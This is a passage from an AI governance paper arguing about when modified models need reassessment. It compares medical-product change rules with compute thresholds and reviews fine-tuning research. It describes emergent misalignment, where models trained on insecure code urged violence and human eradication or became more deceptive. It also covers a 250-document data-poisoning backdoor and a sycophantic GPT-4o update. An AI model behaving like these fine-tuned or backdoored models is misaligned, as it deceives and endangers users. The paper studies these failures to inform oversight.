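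The FDA's hypothetical examples include a monitor that displays two measures of a patient's brain waves. If the manufacturer adds a third, it needs new clearance, because an error in the new calculation could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. If it removes a measure that customers never used, it creates no new risk and can move on to the next question. A manufacturer that adds a timer to stop a motor from overheating can also move on, because the motor could have caused a minor burn at worst.

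Software failures tend to be systematic, so manufacturers cannot use ordinary statistics to estimate how likely they are. When a manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, the FDA tells it to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. AI developers also struggle to estimate how often a changed model will cause serious harm. If they followed the FDA's approach, they would reassess any update that could help someone build a biological weapon, even if they thought that outcome was unlikely.

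The amount of altered code matters much less than what that code does. Putting a new company logo on every screen may involve changes to many parts of the program, but probably doesn't need clearance. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm, such as the one that controls an infusion pump's motor, may need clearance even if the manufacturer claims the same performance and sees the same risks. The FDA reasons that a rewrite may affect performance indirectly. In this case the extent of the change can be enough by itself to require clearance, which is close to judging the change by inputs alone.

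The FDA also advises manufacturers to consider how the software is organized. A change is less risky if engineers built the software from separate modules with clear boundaries, because changing one module is less likely to disturb the others.

### Changes that the FDA clears in advance

A manufacturer that retrains an AI-enabled device every few months might have to apply for clearance each time. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan have three parts. The FDA's December 2024 edition of the same guidance describes them as follows:

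- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how they will affect the device's characteristics and performance.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

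Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles. Its plan might allow retraining on pictures from new cameras and require each version to detect at least 92 percent of melanomas while wrongly flagging no more than 20 percent of harmless moles. The company would test each version on pictures not used in training, mostly from other hospitals. It could immediately release a version that detected 93 percent of melanomas and wrongly flagged 18 percent of harmless moles, but not one that detected only 91 percent of melanomas.

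The plan thus limits both the inputs and the results. It resembles the EU's rule on substantial modification, which lets a provider declare changes beforehand. A device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could have it seized.

The FDA wants a plan to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review. To guard against drift, a manufacturer that later seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan must use the version from before any changes under the plan. The modified version becomes an acceptable comparison only after it has gone through a new submission.

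Other countries may adopt similar arrangements. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), an international forum of device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software to try to harmonize national rules.

Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to guarantee such limits in advance for a general-purpose model. A developer could set minimum scores for the skills it meant to improve, but the FDA's approach also relies on the manufacturer knowing which other results to check.

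### How manufacturers compare a medicine before and after a change

Living cells produce biological medicines such as antibodies and enzymes. The product depends on the cells' surroundings as well as their genes, so a new nutrient, filter or tank can alter it. Manufacturers cannot avoid such changes, and repeating every clinical trial after each one would be unworkable.

Regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States harmonize their technical requirements through a body called ICH. They agreed on a common approach to process changes in its *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2004), usually called Q5E. Under Q5E, a manufacturer that changes its process compares the product made before the change with the product made after it. It begins with laboratory tests of properties such as structure, purity and biological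 activity. If these tests, together with what the manufacturer already knows about the medicine, show that the change has done no harm, it can stop there. If real doubt remains, it goes on to studies in animals or people.

The product made after the change must be highly similar to the one made before it, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about any remaining differences to predict that they won't affect safety or effectiveness. If nobody understands how a difference found in the laboratory would affect patients, that is therefore a reason to do clinical work.

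Q5E resembles the combined rules for AI, since an input triggers the assessment and test results determine how far it goes. But the laboratory tests are themselves a proxy for what happens in patients. Manufacturers may rely on them because earlier research has linked many of the measured properties to effects in the body. Pacchiardi and colleagues wanted their experiment to provide similar evidence before regulators relied on compute.

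### Eprex: a change that tests did not catch

Kidney patients often take epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. Eprex is a brand of epoetin sold outside the United States. In 1998, six years before ICH adopted Q5E, its manufacturer replaced the drug's stabilizer, a blood protein called human serum albumin, with glycine and a detergent called polysorbate 80. The active ingredient stayed the same. In *Immune response and adverse reactions*, Casadevall attributes the change to new European regulations.

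Some patients then developed pure red-cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies that attacked both the drug and their natural hormone, and their bone marrow almost stopped producing red cells. Before 1998, doctors had fully documented only three such cases among people taking epoetins. By September 2002 there were 112 cases with confirmed antibodies. Eprex lost its authorization for injection under the skin that December. Reported cases from January 1998 to April 2004 totaled 175 for Eprex, 11 for Neorecormon, a rival brand, and 5 for Epogen, an American brand. Casadevall notes that cases did not increase in the United States, where the formula still contained albumin.

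The manufacturer was very unlikely to find the problem in an ordinary trial. Between 2001 and 2003, the estimated rate for the new formula was 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year). A year-long trial of 1,000 patients would have had about a one in six chance of including a case. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, the manufacturer would have needed about 16,600 patient-years. Detection was harder still because the anemia took a median of 11 months to appear after first exposure, according to Casadevall. For the change in formula, Casadevall lists studies of the drug's physical and chemical properties and a study of its action in healthy volunteers, neither of which was likely to reveal a rare immune reaction that took months to appear.

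Researchers still dispute the cause. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, published in 2005, reports that a technical investigation identified the "most probable cause" as compounds that leached from uncoated rubber stoppers in some syringes into the formula with polysorbate 80. Other researchers have suspected clumps of damaged epoetin, or clusters of detergent molecules with epoetin attached.

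It is unclear whether the new formula caused the whole increase. The estimated rate for Eprex that still contained albumin was 6 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a third of the rate for the new formula but 30 times Epogen's rate of 0.2. Differences in how patients received the drugs may explain part of that gap, because the cases were closely associated with injection under the skin.

If the stopper explanation is right, the harm came from the new ingredient interacting with a part the manufacturer had not changed. A reviewer who considered only the safety of polysorbate 80, already a familiar ingredient, would have missed the interaction. Fine-tuning can pose the same problem, because the effect of new training data depends on what the model has already learned.

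### Myozyme: a measured difference that delayed a medicine

People with Pompe disease lack an enzyme that breaks down a stored form of sugar, and the buildup damages their muscles. Genzyme made a replacement enzyme, Myozyme. In April 2006 the FDA approved the version made in a 160-liter production tank. According to BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008), European regulators that month approved only the version made in Genzyme's 2,000-liter tank.

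Genzyme then asked the FDA to accept the larger scale as well. In April 2008, the company announced that the FDA had compared the biochemical characteristics of the two versions and classified them as different products (Genzyme, 2008). Genzyme maintained that both were safe and effective. Pink Sheet's *FDA calls one Myozyme different from another* reports that the versions differed in the enzyme's carbohydrate structure, meaning the sugars attached to the protein. Genzyme had to prepare a new license application instead of amending the old one.

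The decision mattered to patients because the 160-liter tank could not supply everyone. According to AMDA's *Myozyme 2000 L Supply Update* (2009), Americans under 18 were still receiving the drug made at that scale in early 2009, while a temporary access program supplied the 2,000-liter version to other patients. Genzyme said that scaling up gradually in this way was standard practice for biological drugs.

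Genzyme later moved to a 4,000-liter scale. The FDA approved that version in 2010 under a separate brand name, Lumizyme, according to Pompe Disease News' *Lumizyme Found Effective in Pompe Disease Patients Previously Taking Myozyme, Trial Shows*. At first the approval did not cover all patients. Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease* explains that no controlled trial had evaluated Lumizyme in patients whose disease began in infancy, or in children under 8 with the later-onset form. The FDA extended the approval to all Pompe patients on August 1, 2014, according to a European Medicines Agency (EMA) report. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the FDA had by then concluded from biochemical and clinical data that the 160-liter and 4,000-liter products were comparable.

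That doesn't prove the FDA was wrong in 2008. Its later conclusion was about a different tank and relied on clinical data that Genzyme hadn't collected by then. The sugars on an enzyme of this kind affect how well muscle cells take it up, so the FDA had a biological reason for caution. But if the difference never mattered to patients, treating the products separately for six years was expensive and unnecessary.

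Lincoln Tsang of the UK BioIndustry Association pointed out in Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* that American, European and Japanese regulators share technical guidelines on comparability. But European regulators had approved the 2,000-liter product from the start, so unlike their American counterparts, they did not have to decide whether it matched a version already on their market.

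### What carries over to AI models

The Code of Practice already covers two of these practices, setting criteria in advance and comparing against a fixed reference model. AI developers could also keep records of updates they considered minor, and reassess any update they had reason to think dangerous, even if it scored well.

The FDA's central question is harder to apply to AI models. An engineer has to trace a change's consequences through the device to decide what it "could" do. Neural networks have no clear boundaries between the weights that support programming and those that support other skills, so almost any fine-tuning run could affect almost anything. The FDA's reasoning about loosely organized software implies more caution in such cases. Applied strictly, the question would require a full assessment of nearly every update, so it would no longer separate important changes from trivial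 ones.

Q5E relies less on foresight, but it needs measurements that people know how to interpret. Biologists know that the sugars on an enzyme can affect its uptake, and they can measure those sugars precisely. Nobody has established a comparable link between a 3-point change on a hacking benchmark and the number of successful attacks on real networks. Two versions of a model will nearly always differ on some test. Evaluators who followed Q5E closely would run the equivalent of a clinical study for each unexplained difference, such as an experiment in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task with each version's help.

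Medicines also have stable uses. Epoetin treats anemia whether or not it contains albumin, so researchers know which patients to study and which outcomes to record. The FDA is already finding stable use harder to ensure with medical devices based on generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. The agency issued a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports the agency's concern that open-ended inputs and changes to the underlying model or its prompts make it harder to confine a device to its intended use. During a long conversation, a chatbot meant to explain test results may start telling the patient what to do. The problem is greater for a general-purpose assistant, which has no defined medical use.

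In the discussion paper, the FDA considers a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on the training of doctors. A manufacturer would run benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use, much as Q5E puts laboratory work before studies in people. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model inside a device as well as their own software. The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. None of this is policy yet, and the agency is taking comments until October 19.

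Monitoring detected the problem with Eprex, though slowly, because doctors had years of experience with epoetin. They knew that pure red-cell aplasia was extremely rare in people taking it, so a few dozen cases stood out. They could also estimate how many people had used each brand and for how long. AI developers know how many conversations their models have, but they seldom learn what users did with the answers, and they may replace a model before a harm with an 11-month delay appears.

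A supporter of output criteria can reply that AI developers have an advantage no drug company has, which is that they can test their products again and again at little cost. They can put the same question to the old and new versions thousands of times without endangering anyone. Suppose that an update raises the rate of some dangerous answer from 6 to 18 per 100,000, the two rates estimated for Eprex. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each version is

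*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The result is about 131,000 answers per version. At one cent to generate and check each answer, the whole comparison would cost about $2,600. The same comparison for a medicine would require 131,000 patient-years in each group.

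An automatic checker that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would produce about 130 false alarms per version, compared with about 8 real failures in the old version and 24 in the new one. People would therefore have to read the flagged answers, which would take a few days. If they confirmed the increase, the developer could restore the old version within hours, whereas patients with antibodies against their own hormone did not recover when Eprex's label changed.

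This is a good argument for testing AI updates much more often than anyone could test a medicine. It applies best to failures that appear in a single answer and that a checker can recognize. Repetition doesn't help if none of the 131,000 questions would provoke the failure, and it can't give earlier evidence of harms that take months of use to develop, such as a person's growing reliance on a chatbot's medical advice.

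## Small training changes with large effects on behavior

Repeated testing finds only the failures that testers think to look for, so it helps if they can use facts about the training to decide which updates to examine. Under a criterion based on the quantity of training, they would examine the large updates. If small updates can change a model's behavior just as much, such a criterion will miss some dangerous changes unless the regulator sets the threshold close to zero.

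### Insecure code and misaligned answers

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, assembled about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models, including Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on these examples. Then they asked the models about subjects unrelated to programming.

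*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the training examples contained only code. Some of the model's answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or advocated eradicating humanity. The researchers named this spread from a narrow task to unrelated subjects "emergent misalignment".

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the results were interesting. On 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6 percent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of selection bias. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still far above the original model's near-zero rate.

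The controls help to explain the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code for similar requests showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Other models were fine-tuned on the same insecure code, except that the user had requested it for a computer security class, and they also showed almost none. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests complied with them more often but gave far fewer misaligned answers to open questions than the insecure-code models, so emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals.

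The classroom control is the biggest problem for a compute rule. Two fine-tuning runs used the same number of examples and nearly the same text, so they took almost the same number of FLOP, but only one produced a broadly misaligned model.

*Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. It reports misaligned answers in up to 50 percent of cases, depending on the model.

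Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that would produce emergent misalignment. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports instead of code, and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They also produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest addition that low-rank adaptation allows.

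A model stores its weights in large tables, and a rank-1 adapter alters one table by multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, the developer trains 5,000 + 14,000 = 19,000 numbers instead of 70 million. In a model with 14 billion weights, that is one trained number for about every 740,000 weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested the number of weights changed as one proxy that researchers might validate. By that measure, the adapter changes 0.5 percent of the model even if every weight in the adapted table counts as changed.

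### How little compute this takes

Suppose the 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each, which makes 3 million tokens, and the original developer trained the model on 18 trillion. The number of parameters cancels, so the fine-tuning used this share of the original compute:

(3 × 10⁶) / (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

The European one-third threshold is two million times higher, and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent threshold is 900,000 times higher. If the model has 32 billion parameters, the run uses about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which takes about 20 minutes on one H100 chip at half its peak speed. The European Commission's fallback limit for ordinary models whose compute is unknown, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is nearly 60,000 times higher.

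These results hold even if the assumptions are inaccurate. If the examples were ten times longer and the developer went through them ten times, the run would still be 20,000 times too small to reach the one-third threshold. Keeping a running total would not help either, because a modifier could repeat the original run two million times before reaching the threshold.

A regulator could lower the threshold to one six-millionth of the original compute, but nearly every fine-tuning run would then exceed it. Compute would no longer separate important updates from trivial ones, and the rule would in effect require reassessment after any training. METR's example policy has a similar requirement, for lighter tests after each phase of post-training.

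Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that their rule concerns capability, while emergent misalignment is a change in propensity. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's broad capabilities and seldom adds much to them. The insecure-code experiment is consistent with that view, since the original GPT-4o could presumably already write violent answers. A large gain in capability from a small amount of training would be a more direct challenge.

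### Reinforcement learning at DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported such a gain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The model answered each problem 16 times. A program rewarded correct final answers, along with the required format, and compared each answer's reward with the average for that problem:

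advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning to copy.

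Average accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When the model answered each problem several times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7 percent. Some accounts, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0 percent instead of 77.9. That paper appeared in February 2025, before DeepSeek revised its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

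DeepSeek's training settings limit how much compute the run could have used. The model generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. The maximum length of an answer was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the maximum, the model would have produced about 211 billion tokens, which is 1.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pre-training. Generating the answers and comparing them with those of earlier versions takes extra operations, but by the usual approximations the total stays below 3 percent of pre-training compute. Most answers were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so the true share was probably below 1 percent.

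If an outside company had done this to DeepSeek's published weights, the compute it used would have been below the one-third threshold by a factor of at least eleven. A threshold of 0.1 percent of the original compute would probably have caught it, but the insecure-code run would have fallen below even that by a factor of about 6,000. A low compute threshold can therefore still help catch large gains in reasoning.

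Some of the improvement came from the model using more compute for each answer. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, answers grew longer and accuracy jumped. A count of training FLOP would not include this extra compute, which users pay for. V3-Base might also have scored more than 15.6 percent if evaluators had worked harder to bring out its ability, so the training may have made existing skills more reliable as well as creating new ones. Either way, a model that is right four times in five is far more useful to someone who needs a correct answer than one that is right once in six.

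Training also led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to mix languages within an answer and write reasoning that was hard to read, neither of which DeepSeek wanted. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that they had pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of altered documents. These documents taught the models a harmless fault that appeared only in response to a particular phrase. About 250 altered documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

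If the necessary number of documents stays fixed as models and their training data grow, a threshold set as a percentage becomes less sensitive, because the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of the total. This applies to the one-third rule, since the amount of training it allows rises with the size of the original run.

The experiment tested a simple fault in fairly small models, so it does not show that 250 documents could teach a complicated harmful behavior or affect the largest current systems. It still raises a problem for any criterion that relies on the developer's own records, because a developer can report how much text it collected from the web but may not know that a stranger wrote part of it to influence the model.

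### How often small fine-tunes do this

Researchers chose or published all these cases because the results were striking. Commercial updates can go wrong too, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did when it made the model flatter its users, but one incident is weak evidence of how often this happens. A supporter of compute thresholds could reasonably argue that most small fine-tunes change nothing important.

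Schreiber and Goldstein's results support that argument for insecure code. They fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also fine-tuned a copy of each on secure code, and repeated everything with a second random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after being trained on secure code, but described a confrontation at gunpoint after being trained on insecure code. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

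Only 2 of the 12 models were significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Three more were worse with one seed, and the other seven showed no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein did reproduce the original finding in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. Larger models were more susceptible, and the two open models that were worse with both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters.

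After training on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, however, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same benchmark. That result is less surprising, because several of the benchmark's categories concern safety and harm, and a model that has learned to endanger patients may do badly on them without generalizing far. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that each of three datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports) misaligned all four models tested, including one whose pre-training had made it markedly better behaved.

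Domingues and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with 13 datasets and eight open models, or 104 fine-tunes in all. They tested each model on eight kinds of misbehavior before and after fine-tuning and left out questions on the subject of the training data. Their measure of change is

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If fine-tuning raises a model's rate of deceptive answers from 20 to 60 percent, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, meaning that the rate rose by half of the maximum possible increase. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's figure may partly reflect lost competence, because its scores on capability tests fell by almost 7 points. Qwen's may be low partly because the model's unusual design kept the adapters from reaching much of the network.

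Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless answers to the same prompts, for 12 of the 13 datasets. These controls showed almost no change, which is the best evidence here that an ordinary small fine-tune does not cause emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this removal of safety features as a known effect, but one that most developers who fine-tune models are probably unaware of. In their own tests, trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety results, which makes the size of the problem hard to estimate.

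*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical of emergent misalignment. Its experiments produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, and a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. But the reversal depended largely on a difference in answer length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could switch models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. The study concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, which is a good reason to doubt any single reported rate. A FLOP count is especially unlikely to predict a change this sensitive to answer length, so the finding does not support a compute criterion.

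None of these studies sampled the updates that developers ship, so the share that goes wrong in practice is unknown. Even if that share is low, compute thresholds could miss much of the danger. Suppose a developer ships 95 small updates, each with a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and 5 large ones, each with a 20 percent chance. The expected number of dangerous updates is 0.95 among the small ones and 1 among the large ones, so a threshold that covered only the large updates would miss almost half of the expected total.

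### Identical compute, different results

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect of insecure code varied with the random seed, even when the model, data and compute stayed the same. With one seed, insecure code lowered the alignment score of Llama-3.1-70B by 0.99 points relative to secure code, which was not statistically significant. With another seed, the drop was 2.06 points and highly significant.

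The learning rate, which sets how far each step of training moves the weights, made an even clearer difference. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o again at 3 percent of the default rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, though the model still learned 97.7 percent of the task. A regulator who asked only for the training data and the FLOP count would be unable to distinguish the low-rate run from the default one.

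The amount of training did matter within a single run. With both seeds, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task by step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and showed no significant misalignment until later in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could often have stopped early and kept most of the benefit.

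This advice is useful for developers who save and test intermediate versions. But it cannot make a threshold work, because a harmless run and a harmful one differed by a few thousand examples. It also doesn't work for all data. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared on average once they had learned 39 percent of the task, and none could learn 90 percent without becoming misaligned.

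### Scoring the data before training

Supporters of input criteria can still argue that developers should look at what is in the training data instead of how much of it there is, and the experiments give them good reason to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers varied the share of subtly harmful medical advice in the training data from none to all. Harmful advice made models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests. This shift was far larger than the shift after correct advice, though a token count would not have distinguished the two kinds of training.

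*Persona Vectors* (2025), by a team that included Anthropic researchers, offers a way to measure content. It relies on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that a description of a trait in ordinary language is enough to start the procedure. For a trait such as flattery, it works like this:

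1. Instruct the model to flatter in one set of conversations and to avoid flattery in another.
2. Average the activations in each set and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector, a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to flattery.
3. Take each prompt in the proposed training data and have the unmodified model write its own answer.
4. Measure how far the activations for the training answer lie along the persona vector, and subtract the same measurement for the model's own answer.
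5. Average these differences over the dataset.

If the training answers average 3.1 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 1.0, the dataset scores 2.1. The subtraction matters because some prompts lead any model to flatter. A dataset whose answers match what the model would have said anyway scores about zero, and training on it should change little.

The team fine-tuned two open models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that encouraged malice, flattery or invented facts to different degrees. After training, it compared how far each model's activations had moved along a persona vector with how strongly the model showed the trait. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, so the movement accounted for 58 to 94 percent of the variation in the trait. The score computed from the data before training also tracked the later behavior closely, and it flagged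 some harmful examples that language-model filters had missed.

These results are impressive, but the team built the datasets to differ widely, which tends to produce high correlations. Ordinary updates would differ much less. The method also requires someone to name the trait in advance, and it requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested predictions that need no access to the target model's activations. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, so size could not explain why only some caused harm. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or the kind of misbehavior. In the final test, about 22 percent of the combinations of model, dataset and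 misbehavior showed a significant deterioration. This figure is not an estimate for ordinary updates, because the researchers had designed many of the datasets to cause misbehavior.

Leading AI models could not reliably predict behavior from the training data alone. When Chen and colleagues showed them a sample of 100 examples, the best model scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some did no better than chance. This is discouraging for consequence scanning as Hacker and Holweg propose it, because their reviewer also has to predict behavior from a description of the data.

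Chen and colleagues did better by dividing up the task. One AI model searched the dataset and reported its flaws. Another rated how consistently the data pushed toward a particular misbehavior and how broadly it encouraged misbehavior in general. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the misbehavior had been in earlier experiments and how prone the target model already was to it. This method scored 0.80 on held-out models and datasets.

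On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the forecasts were right 69.7 percent of the time. Suppose a developer used them on 100 updates, 5 of them dangerous, and they were 70 percent accurate on both the dangerous and the harmless ones. On average, they would flag 3.5 dangerous updates and 28.5 harmless ones, while a random choice of 32 updates would include only 1.6 dangerous ones. The forecasts would therefore be a worthwhile trigger for testing, but a developer who skipped the tests on every update the forecasts did not flag would miss 3 in 10 dangerous updates.

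The effect of training content also depends on the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted its alignment scores afterward, and that the training data had separate effects. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more. A list of forbidden data would therefore be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

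Some harmful training data may not look harmful. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which training on innocuous or unrelated material, including expressions of aesthetic taste, produced emergent misalignment. A government register would be even less likely to reveal the problem than the data itself. McKernon and colleagues proposed recording the amount, type and provenance of training data, but the secure and insecure code might have had identical entries.

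For a very small fine-tune, a developer may have little reason to rely on a forecast. Scoring 6,000 examples with persona vectors requires generating an answer to every prompt and processing the training answers, which takes perhaps two thirds as much compute as the fine-tuning. With about the same amount of compute, the developer could train a copy of the model and test what it does. Forecasts save more compute when the dataset is large, or when the developer has many candidate datasets and wants to discard the worst before training.

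## Large training increments with small effects on behavior

A criterion based on the amount of training can also wrongly flag a large update that has changed the model's behavior very little. How often this happens depends on how much a given amount of extra training usually improves a model.

### How error falls as compute grows

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their test loss. The loss for one token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Test loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

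They found a regular relationship, now called a scaling law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

One third more compute multiplies the loss by (4/3)^(−0.05) ≈ 0.986, a fall of about 1.4 percent. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. For the model with a loss of 2, the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5 to 13.9 percent with one third more compute, and to 16.8 percent with ten times the compute. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

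The law assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each compute budget, but when someone updates an existing model, its size is already set. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for a fixed size, training on one third more text lowers the loss by up to 2.7 percent. The reduction is largest if the model had seen far too little text before, and almost zero if the model is too small to make use of more text.

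The exponent is also uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of particular experiments, with slopes that differ between them, and includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Pistillo and Villalobos used an exponent of 0.15, which is how they found that 14.4 percent more compute produces a detectable improvement. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the same calculation gives

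0.98^(−1/0.05) ≈ 1.50

or 50 percent more compute. If that is right, a modifier could exceed the European one-third threshold without lowering the average error enough for an observer to be sure that it had fallen.

### Why a small fall in error can still matter

Average loss covers every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and further training cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5 but leaves the loss on all other tokens at 2. The model's typical probability for the right answer rises from 5 to 61 percent, while the average loss falls by only about 0.1 percent.

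Long tasks magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12 percent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. At 97 percent per step, it succeeds about 54 percent of the time.

Skeptics regard many such jumps as artifacts of scoring. In the example, a grader who marked each step separately would report a rise from 90 to 97 percent, and the jump appears only because the test gives no credit for a nearly finished task. Other researchers believe that some abilities do appear abruptly as models grow. The all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for deciding whether to reassess a model, because an attack on a computer network that fails at the nineteenth step has still failed. But if the skeptics are right, evaluators who also score the individual steps can anticipate a jump.

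Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a simple account of why progress on a single test looks sudden. They fitted one formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's general capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for propensities. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.09 for its later GPT-4.5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.93 and a slope of 5 (both invented), these models would score 31 and 69 percent. Both would score over 99 percent if the difficulty were 0.5, and about 1 percent or less if it were 3. An evaluator could therefore call the same improvement dramatic or negligible, depending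 on the benchmark.

### GPT-4.5: a large increase in pre-training

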